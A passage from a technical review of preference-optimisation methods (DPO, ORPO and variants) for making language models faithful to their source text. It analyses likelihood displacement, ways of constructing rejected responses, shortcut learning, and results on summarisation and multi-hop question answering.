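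To test the prediction, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. In every model they tried, groups with higher scores showed larger falls in the likelihood of the chosen responses. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more likely. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

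The failure of edit distance matters for faithfulness, where the two responses often differ by a word. If "antibiotics" and "amoxicillin" are single tokens at the end of otherwise identical sentences, the model has the same hidden vectors up to that point for both, and the CHES score is exactly zero. Whether the pair causes displacement then depends on the vectors of the two words themselves, so near-identical wording is not enough to conclude that it will.

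Razin and colleagues also showed that the effect can do practical damage. They trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that each model had written. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusals instead. A faithfulness dataset might carry a similar risk if both responses in a pair are mostly faithful and differ in some minor respect.

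### A dominant push against the rejected response

Cho and colleagues attribute the fall in the chosen response's probability to DPO's loss, which approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. They add that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected probability contains the factor 1/π(rejected), which grows without limit as that probability shrinks.

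The second argument is weaker than it looks. Training adjusts weights, and a given change in the weights moves a tiny probability by a proportionally tiny amount, which cancels the factor. This is why the two pushes on the log-probabilities have equal coefficients in DPO's gradient. Single tokens are still pushed unequally, because the push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability. For example, a chosen token with probability 0.95 gets an upward push of 0.05, while a rejected token with probability 0.05 gets a downward push of 0.95.

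Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, with the rejected ones falling faster. This would also be expected if the cause were similarity between the two responses, so the result of changing the loss is more informative. They replaced the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the current model's probability and the reference model's, which limits the reward for driving the current model's probability to zero. With this change, which they call bounded DPO, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

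### Interference between pairs

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, suggest that training pairs interfere with one another. An update meant for one response also changes the probability of others with related meanings, and across a large dataset these side effects can outweigh the intended change. When they took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response and another similar in meaning became more likely, while the rejected one became less likely. After one step on a whole set of pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

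That seems to conflict with the finding that one pair is enough, but Razin and colleagues recorded the largest fall over many training steps, whereas Kim and colleagues looked at a single step. Interference can plausibly add to displacement without being its only cause. The experiment also varied the number of pairs, not how closely they were related, so it doesn't isolate the effect of shared meaning.

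### The changing role of the rejected response

Wang and colleagues conclude from the probing experiments described earlier that pushing against the rejected response has different effects at different stages of training. An explanation based on a single update, such as squeezing, may therefore not describe a full training run.

Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 models on rejected responses alone, to make them forget selected information. The push away from those responses steadily led the models towards particular alternative answers. When the researchers removed this push early in DPO training, the model won fewer comparisons, even though the push had opposed the model's final answers on unfamiliar prompts at that stage. Removing the push towards the chosen response late in training also lowered the win rate. They conclude that each push restrains the other.

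Their follow-up method gradually shifts weight from the chosen response to the rejected one during training. It beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval with three models, averaged over three runs each. This result is in some tension with the ablation, because the schedule weakens the same push whose early removal did damage. How much the push is weakened presumably matters. None of these results measure displacement directly, but they do count against treating the rejected response as a nuisance to suppress.

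The explanations are compatible, but they imply conflicting criteria for choosing rejected responses. If similarity is the main problem, the two responses should be clearly different. If squeezing is the main problem, the rejected response should not be so different that the model would hardly ever write it. The migraine sentence is different enough to avoid the similarity problem, but the model is so unlikely to write it that squeezing becomes a problem.

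### Changing the weights in the loss

The most common remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen response to DPO's loss. ORPO similarly combines an SFT term with its odds ratio. DPO-Shift instead multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a number f below one. The table applies these losses to the opening example, in which both responses became less likely. The ORPO calculation assumes ten tokens per response because ORPO averages over tokens.

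| Loss | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.403 | falls |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.693 | 0.418 | falls |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.576 | falls |
| DPO + 0.1 × SFT term | 1.693 | 1.603 | falls |
| DPO + 1 × SFT term | 10.693 | 12.403 | rises |
| Bounded DPO, equal mixture | 0.693 | 0.761 | rises |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 1.062 | 1.231 | rises |
| ORPO, λ = 1 | 1.619 | 1.510 | falls |

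This outcome lowers the loss, but training won't necessarily end up there. Whether an SFT term rules it out depends on the term's weight. Cho and colleagues plotted the combined loss and reached the same view. Weights of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's problem in place, a weight of 1 corrected it, and a weight of 10 pulled the model far from the reference. Even at a weight of 1, their Qwen run pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and moved the model a long way from where it started. With β = 0.1, DPO's upward push on the chosen response has a coefficient that starts at 0.05 and shrinks, while the SFT term's coefficient stays at 1, so most of the training on the chosen response is ordinary SFT.

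DPO-Shift works less directly. The opening example would still lower its loss at any f above about 0.22, but each step balances the two responses differently. Yang and colleagues show that a DPO-Shift step leaves the chosen response more likely than a DPO step would whenever the gradients of the two responses point in broadly the same direction. For Llama 3, they did so in 71.4 per cent of UltraFeedback test pairs. In the rest, a smaller f makes the chosen response less likely than it would be under DPO. DPO-Shift also reduces the margin between the two responses, so the model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one less often.

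With f = 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.475, against 18.996 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical token probability, so those probabilities were about 0.22 and 0.05. This large difference did not carry over to answer quality. On MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4o, the same setting scored 6.444 with Llama 3, against 6.513 for DPO, and tied with DPO at 6.875 with Qwen 2. Other settings did better, including f = 0.9 with Llama (6.738) and a schedule rising from 0.95 to 1 with Qwen (7.044). At f = 0.5, both models scored well below DPO, though still above SFT. Penalizing the rejected response to some degree was evidently useful, even though it caused some displacement.

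### ORPO and DPO on cross-lingual edits

*Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (Wu, Ding et al., 2025) compares preference methods on a task close to context faithfulness. The model receives a changed fact in English, which may contradict what it learned in pretraining, and must use it to answer questions in Chinese. Training began with SFT, followed by a second stage that paired correct Chinese answers with flawed outputs, such as answers in English or crude transliterations.

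The scores average four measures: accuracy on the edited fact, accuracy on rephrased questions, preservation of unrelated answers, and use of the new fact in related questions. SFT alone averaged 83.41. Adding ORPO raised this to 86.41, CPO to 85.78 and KTO to 85.17. Adding DPO lowered it to 83.26 according to the printed average, or to 81.77 when calculated from the four component scores, so either the printed average or one of the components is wrong.

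Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to DPO's lack of an SFT term on the chosen response. The results partly fit this explanation. ORPO and CPO both have such a term, and both improved on SFT. But KTO also improved without one, so lacking the term is not enough to cause a decline. KTO may protect the probability of desirable responses in another way, by rewarding the model for raising them above a baseline. Displacement would then be the cause, and an SFT term would be one of several ways to prevent it.

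The comparison cannot settle this, because Wu and colleagues do not report how the probability of the chosen answers changed under any method. DPO's β or learning rate may have suited the task badly, and Wu and colleagues do not describe tuning each method separately. ORPO also differs from DPO in more than its SFT term. A direct test would train DPO with and without an SFT term, keep everything else fixed, including the preference pairs, and track the log-probability of the chosen answers in both runs.

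Wu and colleagues say that the preference stage was especially useful for correcting language and format, for example by writing a year in the Chinese style. Some of ORPO's three-point advantage over SFT may therefore reflect better-formed answers rather than closer attention to the supplied fact.

### What an SFT term cannot guarantee

An SFT term does not guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely. In the table, ORPO's loss at λ = 1 falls even though the chosen response has lost probability. Hong and colleagues saw the log-probabilities of both responses fall when they trained Mistral with λ = 1.

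Making the chosen response more likely does not guarantee a better model. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering out similar pairs raised refusals further. Cho and colleagues found that adding the term raised the small Qwen model's instruction-following score from 25.25 to 25.95 but lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 27.45 to 26.91 per cent. They ran each configuration once, so differences this small may be noise. Plain DPO still scored higher than SFT on instruction following (25.25 against 23.03), despite the displacement.

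For faithfulness, the larger gap is that an SFT term protects only the chosen wording and doesn't control what replaces the rejected one. Suppose that when naming the treatment in the hospital sentence, the model gives the chosen word "antibiotics" a probability of 0.60, the rejected word "amoxicillin" 0.30, and "azithromycin" 0.02. After training, these probabilities are 0.65, 0.02 and 0.25. This doesn't count as displacement, because the chosen word became more likely. But the model still names one of the two unrecorded drugs 27% of the time, down from 32%.

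## How unfaithful responses are made for training

Human annotators can write unfaithful responses or select them from a model's output, but this is expensive, and Duong and colleagues warn that the labels may not carry over to another domain. Researchers therefore often produce rejected responses automatically, by altering a good answer to make it unfaithful, changing the source so that it contradicts the answer a model remembers, sampling several outputs and rejecting the one with the lowest score, or generating text partly without the source.

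Each approach targets a particular flaw, but a model can lower the DPO or ORPO loss by learning any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses. If the rejected responses are always longer, for example, the model can lower the loss by writing shorter responses. The table applies the four approaches to the hospital record. Its last column lists shortcuts the model might learn because of how each pair is built, though only some of these have been observed.

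| Method | Possible rejected response | Flaw to avoid | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a support | The correct sentence without its citation to the record | Claims with no stated support | Attach citations to everything |
| Swap a fact in the source | "Antibiotics", when the edited record says "antivirals" | Answering from memory | Copy any suitable name from the source |
| Sample and score | The model's own lowest-scoring sentence | Whatever the scorer penalises | Write short, vague sentences |
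| Mix in text written without the source | A sentence that adds amoxicillin and a history of smoking | Details supplied by pretraining | Quote the source instead of summarising it |

### Shortcuts in the pairs

Preference pairs can differ in length by accident, as in *VisualDeltas* (2026), which builds them from a model's answers to clear and degraded versions of the same image. The answers to degraded images were consistently longer, and after DPO the model's answers became shorter as well as more accurate. Shorter answers were welcome in that setting, but they would be a confound in a faithfulness study, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to include an unsupported one.

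A model can also learn to follow a shortcut in the prompt, even when every training label is correct. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, with the correct letter as the chosen response and a random wrong letter as the rejected one. Every prompt also contained a cue that reliably marked the correct answer. When the researchers then moved the cue to a wrong letter, the model gave that letter the highest score 80.9 per cent of the time with β at 0.05, and 61.9 per cent with β at 0.1.

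The opening words of a response may matter more than a developer expects. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) cut the responses in a general preference dataset to 40 or 50 per cent of their length and found little change in the model that DPO produced. An invented dosage often comes at the end of a sentence. If the chosen responses tend to open with "According to the record", the model can lower its loss a good deal by learning to favour that opening, without learning to avoid the invented dosage.

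### Damaging a good answer

One precaution is to make the preferred and rejected responses alike except for the flaw. *TrueBrief* (2026) does this by editing reference summaries. One edit alters names and other entities so that the summary contradicts its source. Another has Llama-3.1-8B paraphrase a sentence and add baseless information while keeping the original meaning. The edited summary stays close to the reference in wording and style, so length and tone do little to distinguish the two. DPO on these pairs clearly improved faithfulness in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, though its advantage over standard fine-tuning was smaller for larger models.

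*Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) makes similar edits to long answers. It replaces entities or the relations between them, or prompts a model to rewrite the faithful answer unfaithfully. Using several kinds of edit matters because a model is unlikely to learn to avoid a flaw that never appears in its training pairs. For example, training only on swapped names would not teach it to keep the condition in "antibiotics, if the fever persists".

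One way to make an unfaithful response is to keep a claim but remove its support, such as a citation or a reasoning step. LongFaith, a method for answering questions from long documents, builds its rejected answers around three flaws of this general kind. This is meant to teach the model that claims need support. But if only the chosen answers have citations, the model can lower the loss by adding citations everywhere, including to passages it never used. A check that only counts citations would score this as an improvement.

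Another method is to remove the evidence for the answer from the source but keep the question, so that the right response becomes "I don't know". Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* by replacing the key fact in a passage or making it vague. They trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards sampled answers instead of using preference pairs, but their finding about shortcuts is about the data, so it should apply to pairs too.

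In one run, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on multi-hop questions only with sufficient passages and on single-hop questions only with insufficient ones. The model then answered 63.4 per cent of the multi-hop questions whose passages lacked the key fact, and declined 61.7 per cent of the single-hop questions it could have answered. When they swapped the pairing, it declined 95.6 per cent of answerable multi-hop questions and answered 83.2 per cent of unanswerable single-hop ones. The model had apparently learned to recognise the dataset instead of checking the passage. When they trained it on each question with both kinds of passage, all four error rates fell below 19 per cent.

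Changing the conclusion an explanation argues for can make it unfaithful. *VULREAD* (Mukhtar, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to finding security flaws in computer code. A larger model writes one analysis of a function with the correct label (vulnerable or not) and another with the label flipped, and a smaller model trains on the pair with ORPO. Because the two analyses reach opposite verdicts, the smaller model can largely tell them apart by getting the verdict right, even if the cause it states is wrong.

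A model can correctly flag code as vulnerable but give the wrong cause, as an earlier ORPO-trained system, R2Vul, did. On the PrimeVul dataset, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.58 for detecting vulnerable code but only 0.036 for naming the type of weakness, averaged over types. In one case it correctly flagged a function that leaks memory, then blamed a different memory error and cited an unrelated vulnerability report. Mukhtar and colleagues raised the score for naming the type to 0.356. They kept the flipped labels but made both analyses link specific parts of the code to specific weakness types, using a database of security knowledge as a guide. Flipping the labels evidently did not in itself prevent the model from learning causes, provided the analyses described them in enough detail.

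### Swapping facts in the source

In the Berlin example, the source and the model's memory agreed, so the answer could have come from either. Editing the source can make them disagree. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang et al., 2024) starts from chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database, and replaces some of them with false ones of the same type. In one example, the source says that the footballer Bobby Moore was American and that Željko Komšić leads the United States. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country. The chosen response uses reasoning based on the source to reach the answer Komšić, while the rejected response uses reasoning based on the real facts to reach Charles III.

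Both responses come from the same sentence templates, so length and format give few cues for telling them apart. The rejected response is a realistic error, since a model with broad knowledge would tend to write it. On single-hop questions, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the altered source from 61.5 to 92.3 per cent for Llama-2-7B-chat. SFT on the faithful responses alone reached 63.2 per cent, and across four models and three question sets it never gained more than about two points. Such a small gain is surprising for direct training on the desired answers, so the SFT run may have been too weak to be a fair baseline.

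Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, apply the same idea on a larger scale, with 99,094 altered examples from two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. They first ran a program that recognises named entities over SQuAD's passages, which gave them a bank of 76,953 people, places, organisations, dates and so on. For each question, the pipeline then

1. matches the answer to an entity in the passage,
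2. draws a replacement of the same type from the bank, between 0.3 and 3 times as long as the original,
3. replaces every occurrence of the original in the passage, and
4. discards the example if it fails any of six checks, for instance if the replacement was already in the passage.

About 57 per cent of the questions remained. Most of the others were dropped because their answers were descriptive phrases or other text that was not a named entity, so a model can learn little about such answers from the dataset.

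In one example, the passage says that the Virgin Mary appeared to Kiyomori, instead of Saint Bernadette Soubirous, at Lourdes in 1858. The dataset stores both answers, so a developer could use "Kiyomori" as the chosen response and the saint's name as the rejected one, although the dataset does not label them as a preference pair. Ju and colleagues did not train a model on the data, so its value for training is untested.

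A model could learn two shortcuts from pairs built this way. The passage normally contains the replacement answer but not the original, so a model can solve every such pair by preferring the name that appears in the text. It never has to reject a name that is in the passage but answers a different question, and choosing such a name is a common way to misread a document. Random replacements can also look out of place. One passage has the actor David Soul born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox. A model could learn to choose the name that looks out of place, which would not help with an ordinary document.

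The quality audit's 100 per cent pass rate is limited evidence that the examples are sound. The audit covered 200 examples, all from SQuAD, and its automatic checks largely repeat the filters that the examples had already passed. One of the three examples that Ju and colleagues print, from TriviaQA, gives "Sri Lanka" as the faithful answer, but the supposedly altered passage still says the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. That may be a slip in the table, but training on the example as printed would reward an unfaithful answer.

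### Sampling outputs and rejecting the worst

A model's own outputs can be better training material than edited text because they contain the errors the model actually makes, rather than the ones an editor thought of. In Singh and colleagues' work, for example, student models improved more when trained to reject their own wrong reasoning than when trained to reject the teacher's.

The difficulty is finding the unfaithful parts of a response. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) has a language model summarise documents and GPT-4o mark every unfaithful span. Summaries with no marked spans become positive examples and the rest become negative ones. If GPT-4o consistently misses one kind of error, summaries with only that kind are labelled positive. Summaries that make fewer claims are also less likely to have marked spans, so a model trained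 on these labels could learn to leave things out.

*Teaching with Lies* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to detect hallucinations. Using curated hallucinated answers, ranked by difficulty, as the rejected responses gave better results than using the model's natural mistakes. Detecting hallucinations is a different task from avoiding them, but the result suggests that a model doesn't necessarily learn much from a rejected response just because it is wrong.

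Fresh samples do not always help either. Singh and colleagues replaced their fixed set of wrong student reasoning with one collected from the current student after every pass through the data. This lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points for TinyLlama and 3.5 for the InternLM student. An equal mixture of old and new samples did best, beating the fixed set by almost two points with both students. Singh and colleagues think the newer errors were closer to correct reasoning but too similar to one another.

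### SCOPE: writing part of the answer without the source

Duong and colleagues' method, SCOPE, does not need a checker. They say that the ideal approach would be to collect unfaithful outputs from a fine-tuned model, but that detecting them automatically is too unreliable. Instead, they simulate the errors by having a model without access to the source write some of the words.

The method begins with a dataset of sources and reference texts, split into two halves. SFT on the first half turns a pretrained model into one that can do the task. The second half provides the preference pairs, with each reference text as the chosen response. To write the rejected response, SCOPE repeats these steps for every token:

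1. Draw a random number that equals 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise.
2. If it is 0, sample the next token from the fine-tuned model, given the source and the text so far.
3. If it is 1, sample the next token from the original pretrained model, given only the text so far.
4. Add the token to the text and continue.

Suppose the text so far is "45-year-old man with a cough due to pneumonia is given". If the draw is 0, the fine-tuned model writes next, probably "antibiotics". If the draw is 1, the pretrained model writes next. It has no access to the record, but the text so far includes "pneumonia", so it may well write "amoxicillin". Both models add to the same text, so the fine-tuned model then has to continue from the error. The resulting response is fluent and related to the source but wrong in places. DPO training then starts from the fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference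 model, with β set to 0.1.

The main baseline is SFT on the whole dataset for three passes, so both methods use the same sources and reference texts, and only SCOPE adds rejected responses. This is close to a controlled test of adding rejected responses, though SCOPE also trains on the references in the second half with a different loss. Using only half the data for the first stage lowered faithfulness only slightly on ToTTo, a dataset of Wikipedia tables with one-sentence descriptions. On its validation set, SFT scored 45.6 for faithfulness with half the examples and 46.0 with all of them.

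The table gives the test results for Llama-2-7B. NLI and AlignScore use trained models to judge whether the source supports the output. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how much wording the output shares with the reference text.

| Dataset | Faithfulness measure | SFT | SCOPE | Overlap measure | SFT | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (tables) | NLI | 46.42 | 51.88 | not available | – | – |
| E2E (restaurants) | NLI | 92.62 | 94.64 | BLEU | 41.81 | 38.70 |
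| FeTaQA (questions on tables) | NLI | 39.06 | 42.97 | BLEU | 39.72 | 38.96 |
| WebNLG (fact lists) | NLI | 79.36 | 83.42 | BLEU | 48.37 | 48.16 |
| SAMSum (chats) | AlignScore | 80.66 | 83.67 | ROUGE-L | 45.20 | 42.15 |
| XSum (news) | AlignScore | 56.25 | 65.10 | ROUGE-L | 34.92 | 27.58 |
| PubMed (medical studies) | AlignScore | 46.89 | 58.17 | ROUGE-L | 24.58 | 24.00 |

The gains were less uniform with other models. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score on E2E fell from 93.39 to 91.61. Duong and colleagues also chose α using the same NLI or AlignScore measure on validation data, which tends to inflate those scores, so the other evidence matters more.

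Five people each compared SCOPE's descriptions with those of SFT on 25 ToTTo tables, 125 in total. They judged SCOPE more faithful in 50 cases (40.0 per cent) and less faithful in 19 (15.2 per cent), a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The other 44.8 per cent were ties, which included pairs where both descriptions contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often SCOPE was fully faithful. GPT-4's judgements on the ToTTo test set were similar, with SCOPE winning 35.0 per cent of comparisons and losing 17.7 per cent.

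On ToTTo, a measure of how much of the table's content appears in the description rose from 80.55 to 86.11 with SCOPE, so its good scores did not come from leaving facts out. Using ORPO instead of DPO as the loss made little difference, as earlier comparisons would suggest. On the ToTTo validation set, ORPO scored 49.3 on NLI and DPO 49.9, compared with 46.0 for SFT.

### What the loss of overlap means

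ROUGE-L on XSum falls from 34.92 to 27.58, the largest drop in the table. Duong and colleagues play this down because overlap with a reference text is a poor guide to faithfulness. The reference can itself contain details that the source lacks, and a model that stops imitating such details becomes more faithful but overlaps less with the reference.

That is probably only part of the explanation. XSum asks for a single, highly abstractive sentence, and Duong and colleagues observed that SCOPE's summaries tend to quote the article directly. The training pairs encourage this because a rejected response is full of words that were easy to guess without the source, so words that could only have come from the source are a good sign of a chosen one. Copying those words is safe, but it doesn't always make a good summary. One output, which GPT-4 preferred to the SFT summary, reads in part: 'Bristol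 City boss Lee Johnson "hurts" to be "ashamed"'. The quoted words are all in the article, but the sentence barely makes sense.

Another preferred output reports that a football club has signed "Nicky Fischer for an undisclosed fee". The article, as printed, doesn't give the player's first name or mention a fee. The summary still scored 82.65 out of 100 on AlignScore, perhaps because it also quotes the player. The SFT summary was worse because it named a different player, but an automatic measure that is lenient towards copied phrases will overstate the gain from a method that encourages copying.

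β controls part of this trade. On XSum, a β of 0.1 gave an AlignScore of 65.37 and a ROUGE-L of 30.66. With β at 1, which keeps the model closer to its reference, the figures were 59.30 and 33.80.

### How hard a rejected response should be

α sets how far the rejected text strays from the source. Duong and colleagues show this with a table that lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as South Carolina's 76th governor, in office from December 1874:

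- At α = 0, the output says just that.
- At α = 0.1, it adds that he was the first governor elected by popular vote, which the table does not support.
- At α = 0.5, he has become the 7th governor, took office in 1974, and had also served in Congress.
- At α = 0.8, the text is about a Japanese astronomer.

Training Llama-2-7B on ToTTo with different values of α produced three regimes. When α was low, the model struggled to tell the two responses apart and lowered the probability of both, a case of likelihood displacement. Its output degenerated into repetition, and both BLEU and faithfulness fell. When α was high, the model could already tell the responses apart, so it learned little and ended up close to one trained with ordinary SFT. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. At 0.5, the probability of the reference texts held steady while that of the rejected ones fell. SAMSum showed a similar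 pattern. For the remaining datasets, the researchers searched only between 0.4 and 0.6, so the values they chose are not separate evidence for that range.

α changes several things at once, so this result may not show that rejected responses of medium difficulty work best. As α rises, the rejected text becomes less similar to the reference, contains more errors and is more likely to contain at least one. The sentence at α = 0 is correct, so training against it penalises a faithful description, whatever the loss function. Some of the damage at low α may therefore come from rejecting correct text rather than from the similarity of the pair. The text at α = 0.5 has several errors in one sentence, so SCOPE's best setting produces less subtle errors than the single wrong word in the "amoxicillin" example.

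Xiao, Ye and colleagues found a similar middle range with sampled responses in *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025). They drew 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and ran DPO on pairs taken from different points in the score distribution. Rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the mean worked better than the usual practice of rejecting the lowest scorer. When the chosen response was two standard deviations above it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, about three points higher than with the usual practice. Rejecting a response one standard deviation above the mean gave only 34.6 per cent.

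Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. When samples are few, they recommend using the worst of five as the rejected response. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean and the worst of 200 about 2.7 below, so the useful range of scores for rejected responses seems fairly wide. These results concern general chat quality, and a reward model's score does not measure faithfulness.

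Other researchers disagree about whether the hardest examples help. *HPS* (2025) argues for focusing on rejected responses that closely resemble the best one, because a model is most likely to mistake these for good answers. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that filtering out overly difficult examples improved DPO. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), once the two responses differ enough, making the rejected one worse helps little, and the quality of the chosen response matters more.

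Much of this disagreement may be due to differences in how certain the labels are. When an editor has changed "antibiotics" to "amoxicillin", the rejected sentence is known to be wrong, however close it is to the chosen one. TrueBrief's edits are of this kind, and DPO could learn from them. When a sampler or a noisy mixture produces the rejected text, a close match to the chosen text is often another good answer, so the label is more likely to be correct when the two texts are further apart. Duong and colleagues could separate the two explanations by training only on low-α outputs with a confirmed error. If the probability of the reference texts still collapsed, the cause would be closeness rather than wrong labels.

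## Answering questions from documents

Questions with short answers are convenient for testing the effect of rejected responses, because a program can check thousands of answers against the known correct ones. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used such questions in *LONGFAITH* to compare ORPO with SFT. The comparison was unusually direct because both methods used the same chosen responses.

### How LongFaith builds its pairs

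The training questions come from MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles. Each question comes with 20 documents, labels marking the few that matter, and the correct answer. One question is effectively about when Scotland colonised Panama (the answer is 1698), but it names neither country. The reader has to identify Panama from a district called Alanje, and Scotland from a church in Lockerbie, the town known for a bombing by Gaddafi's Libya.

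A language model, the generator, writes all the responses. For the chosen response, its prompt contains the question, the relevant documents and the correct answer, and tells it to reason step by step, citing documents by number. For each kind of rejected response, the prompt leaves something out:

- **The verified answer.** The generator sees all 20 documents and must cite them, but it has to find the answer itself. For the Panama question it concluded 1903.
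- **The citations.** The generator sees the relevant documents and the answer, with no instruction to cite. It reached 1698 by sound steps.
- **The documents.** The generator sees only the question and the answer. It placed the bombing in Loughborough, England, recalled that Spain had colonised Panama, and settled on 1698 anyway.

These flaws are less distinct than they look. The response without citations still refers to "the document on Alanje" and others by title, so it lacks only the bracketed numbers. The response without documents also lacks citations. Nobody checked that the unverified responses were wrong, and a capable generator will often produce the right answer unaided, so some rejected responses are probably correct and properly cited.

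The chosen responses also have a weakness as examples of reasoning. The generator had the answer before it wrote the steps, much like the model that worked backwards from a hint in a trigonometry problem. Even if the documents support every step, the steps may not show how to find the answer. Training partly makes up for this because the trained model is given all 20 documents without the answer, so it has to do the searching that the generator skipped.

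### The same answers with and without rejected ones

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 2,000 MuSiQue questions. Their appendix gives one list of settings for both methods: one pass through the data, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and updates to a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Each run took only about 64 steps of 32 examples. The matched settings avoid the problem in Hong and colleagues' OPT experiments, where ORPO trained for longer than SFT. But the same learning rate may suit one loss better than the other, so one method may not have performed at its best.

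The weight λ on ORPO's odds-ratio term was 0.1, so this version of ORPO is mostly SFT with a small penalty on the flawed responses.

The table gives exact-match scores with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator. Exact match is the percentage of questions for which the words after "The answer is" match the reference answer. 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA also contain multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, but the model did not train on them. Each test set has 500 questions.

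| Training | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to cite | 19.0 | 39.2 | 30.4 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 40.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| ORPO, rejecting unverified answers | 44.0 | 56.0 | 54.4 |
| ORPO, rejecting missing citations | 43.6 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
| ORPO, rejecting missing documents | 41.4 | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| ORPO, rejecting all three | 46.6 | 59.0 | 58.6 |

With all three kinds of rejected response, ORPO beat SFT by 6.0, 3.6 and 5.0 points. With only one kind, its gains were mostly under 3 points, and when the rejected responses were those with missing citations, it scored 2.2 points below SFT on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Yang and colleagues say that every preference dataset outperformed SFT, but that last result contradicts this.

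Two models tested on 500 questions can easily differ by 3 points by chance, so the ranking of the single flaws means little. The mixture's advantage is more interesting because the mixture did best on all three test sets with the same number of training examples. One plausible reason is that training on a single flaw lets the model learn a shortcut, such as adding citations everywhere, which doesn't help it reject a cited response with the wrong answer.

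The breakdown by question type suggests that ORPO's gains had more than one cause. On MuSiQue, ORPO gained 3.1 points on two-hop questions, 10.4 on three-hop and 6.5 on four-hop. One would expect larger gains on questions with more hops if the model had become better at combining documents.

The HotpotQA results are less encouraging. The test has 412 "bridge" questions, in which one fact leads to the next, and 88 that compare two things. ORPO correctly answered 11 more bridge questions and 14 more comparison questions than SFT, so over half the gain came from less than a fifth of the test. MuSiQue's answers are specific details such as names and dates, so a model trained on them may answer "India" when asked whether two film directors come from the same country, although the reference answer is "yes". SFT on the unverified responses scored 64.8 per cent on comparison questions, against 37.5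 for SFT on the chosen responses and 53.4 for ORPO. Some of ORPO's gain on HotpotQA may therefore come from answering in the expected form.

### Four generators

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from three other generators, always training the same Llama model. They also tested on LongBench, a collection of tasks with longer inputs. Its single-document questions come from two datasets, one of them about research papers. Its multi-document questions come from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA again, with prompts six to nine times as long. Each cell shows exact match for SFT, then ORPO, with the difference in brackets.

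| Generator | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | LongBench, single document | LongBench, multiple documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.4, 41.2 (+5.8) | 59.4, 57.4 (−2.0) | 54.6, 55.6 (+1.0) | 9.9, 14.7 (+4.8) | 42.2, 44.0 (+1.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6, 46.6 (+6.0) | 55.4, 59.0 (+3.6) | 53.6, 58.6 (+5.0) | 14.1, 15.4 (+1.3) | 43.0, 44.8 (+1.8) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.8, 50.4 (+5.6) | 54.0, 52.8 (−1.2) | 54.4, 57.2 (+2.8) | 16.0, 16.4 (+0.4) | 44.8, 48.3 (+3.5) |
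| GPT-4o mini | 41.6, 48.4 (+6.8) | 64.6, 59.8 (−4.8) | 55.4, 49.8 (−5.6) | 16.9, 15.9 (−1.0) | 47.2, 45.0 (−2.2) |

On MuSiQue, ORPO gained between 5.6 and 6.8 points with every generator. All the runs share the same test questions, but four gains of nearly equal size from four different training sets are unlikely to be luck.

On the two test sets the model had not trained on, ORPO's advantage mostly disappeared. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it was ahead with only one of the four generators and was 1.1 points behind on average. On HotpotQA, it was ahead with three, but it was 5.6 points behind with GPT-4o mini data, which reduced its average gain to 0.8 points.

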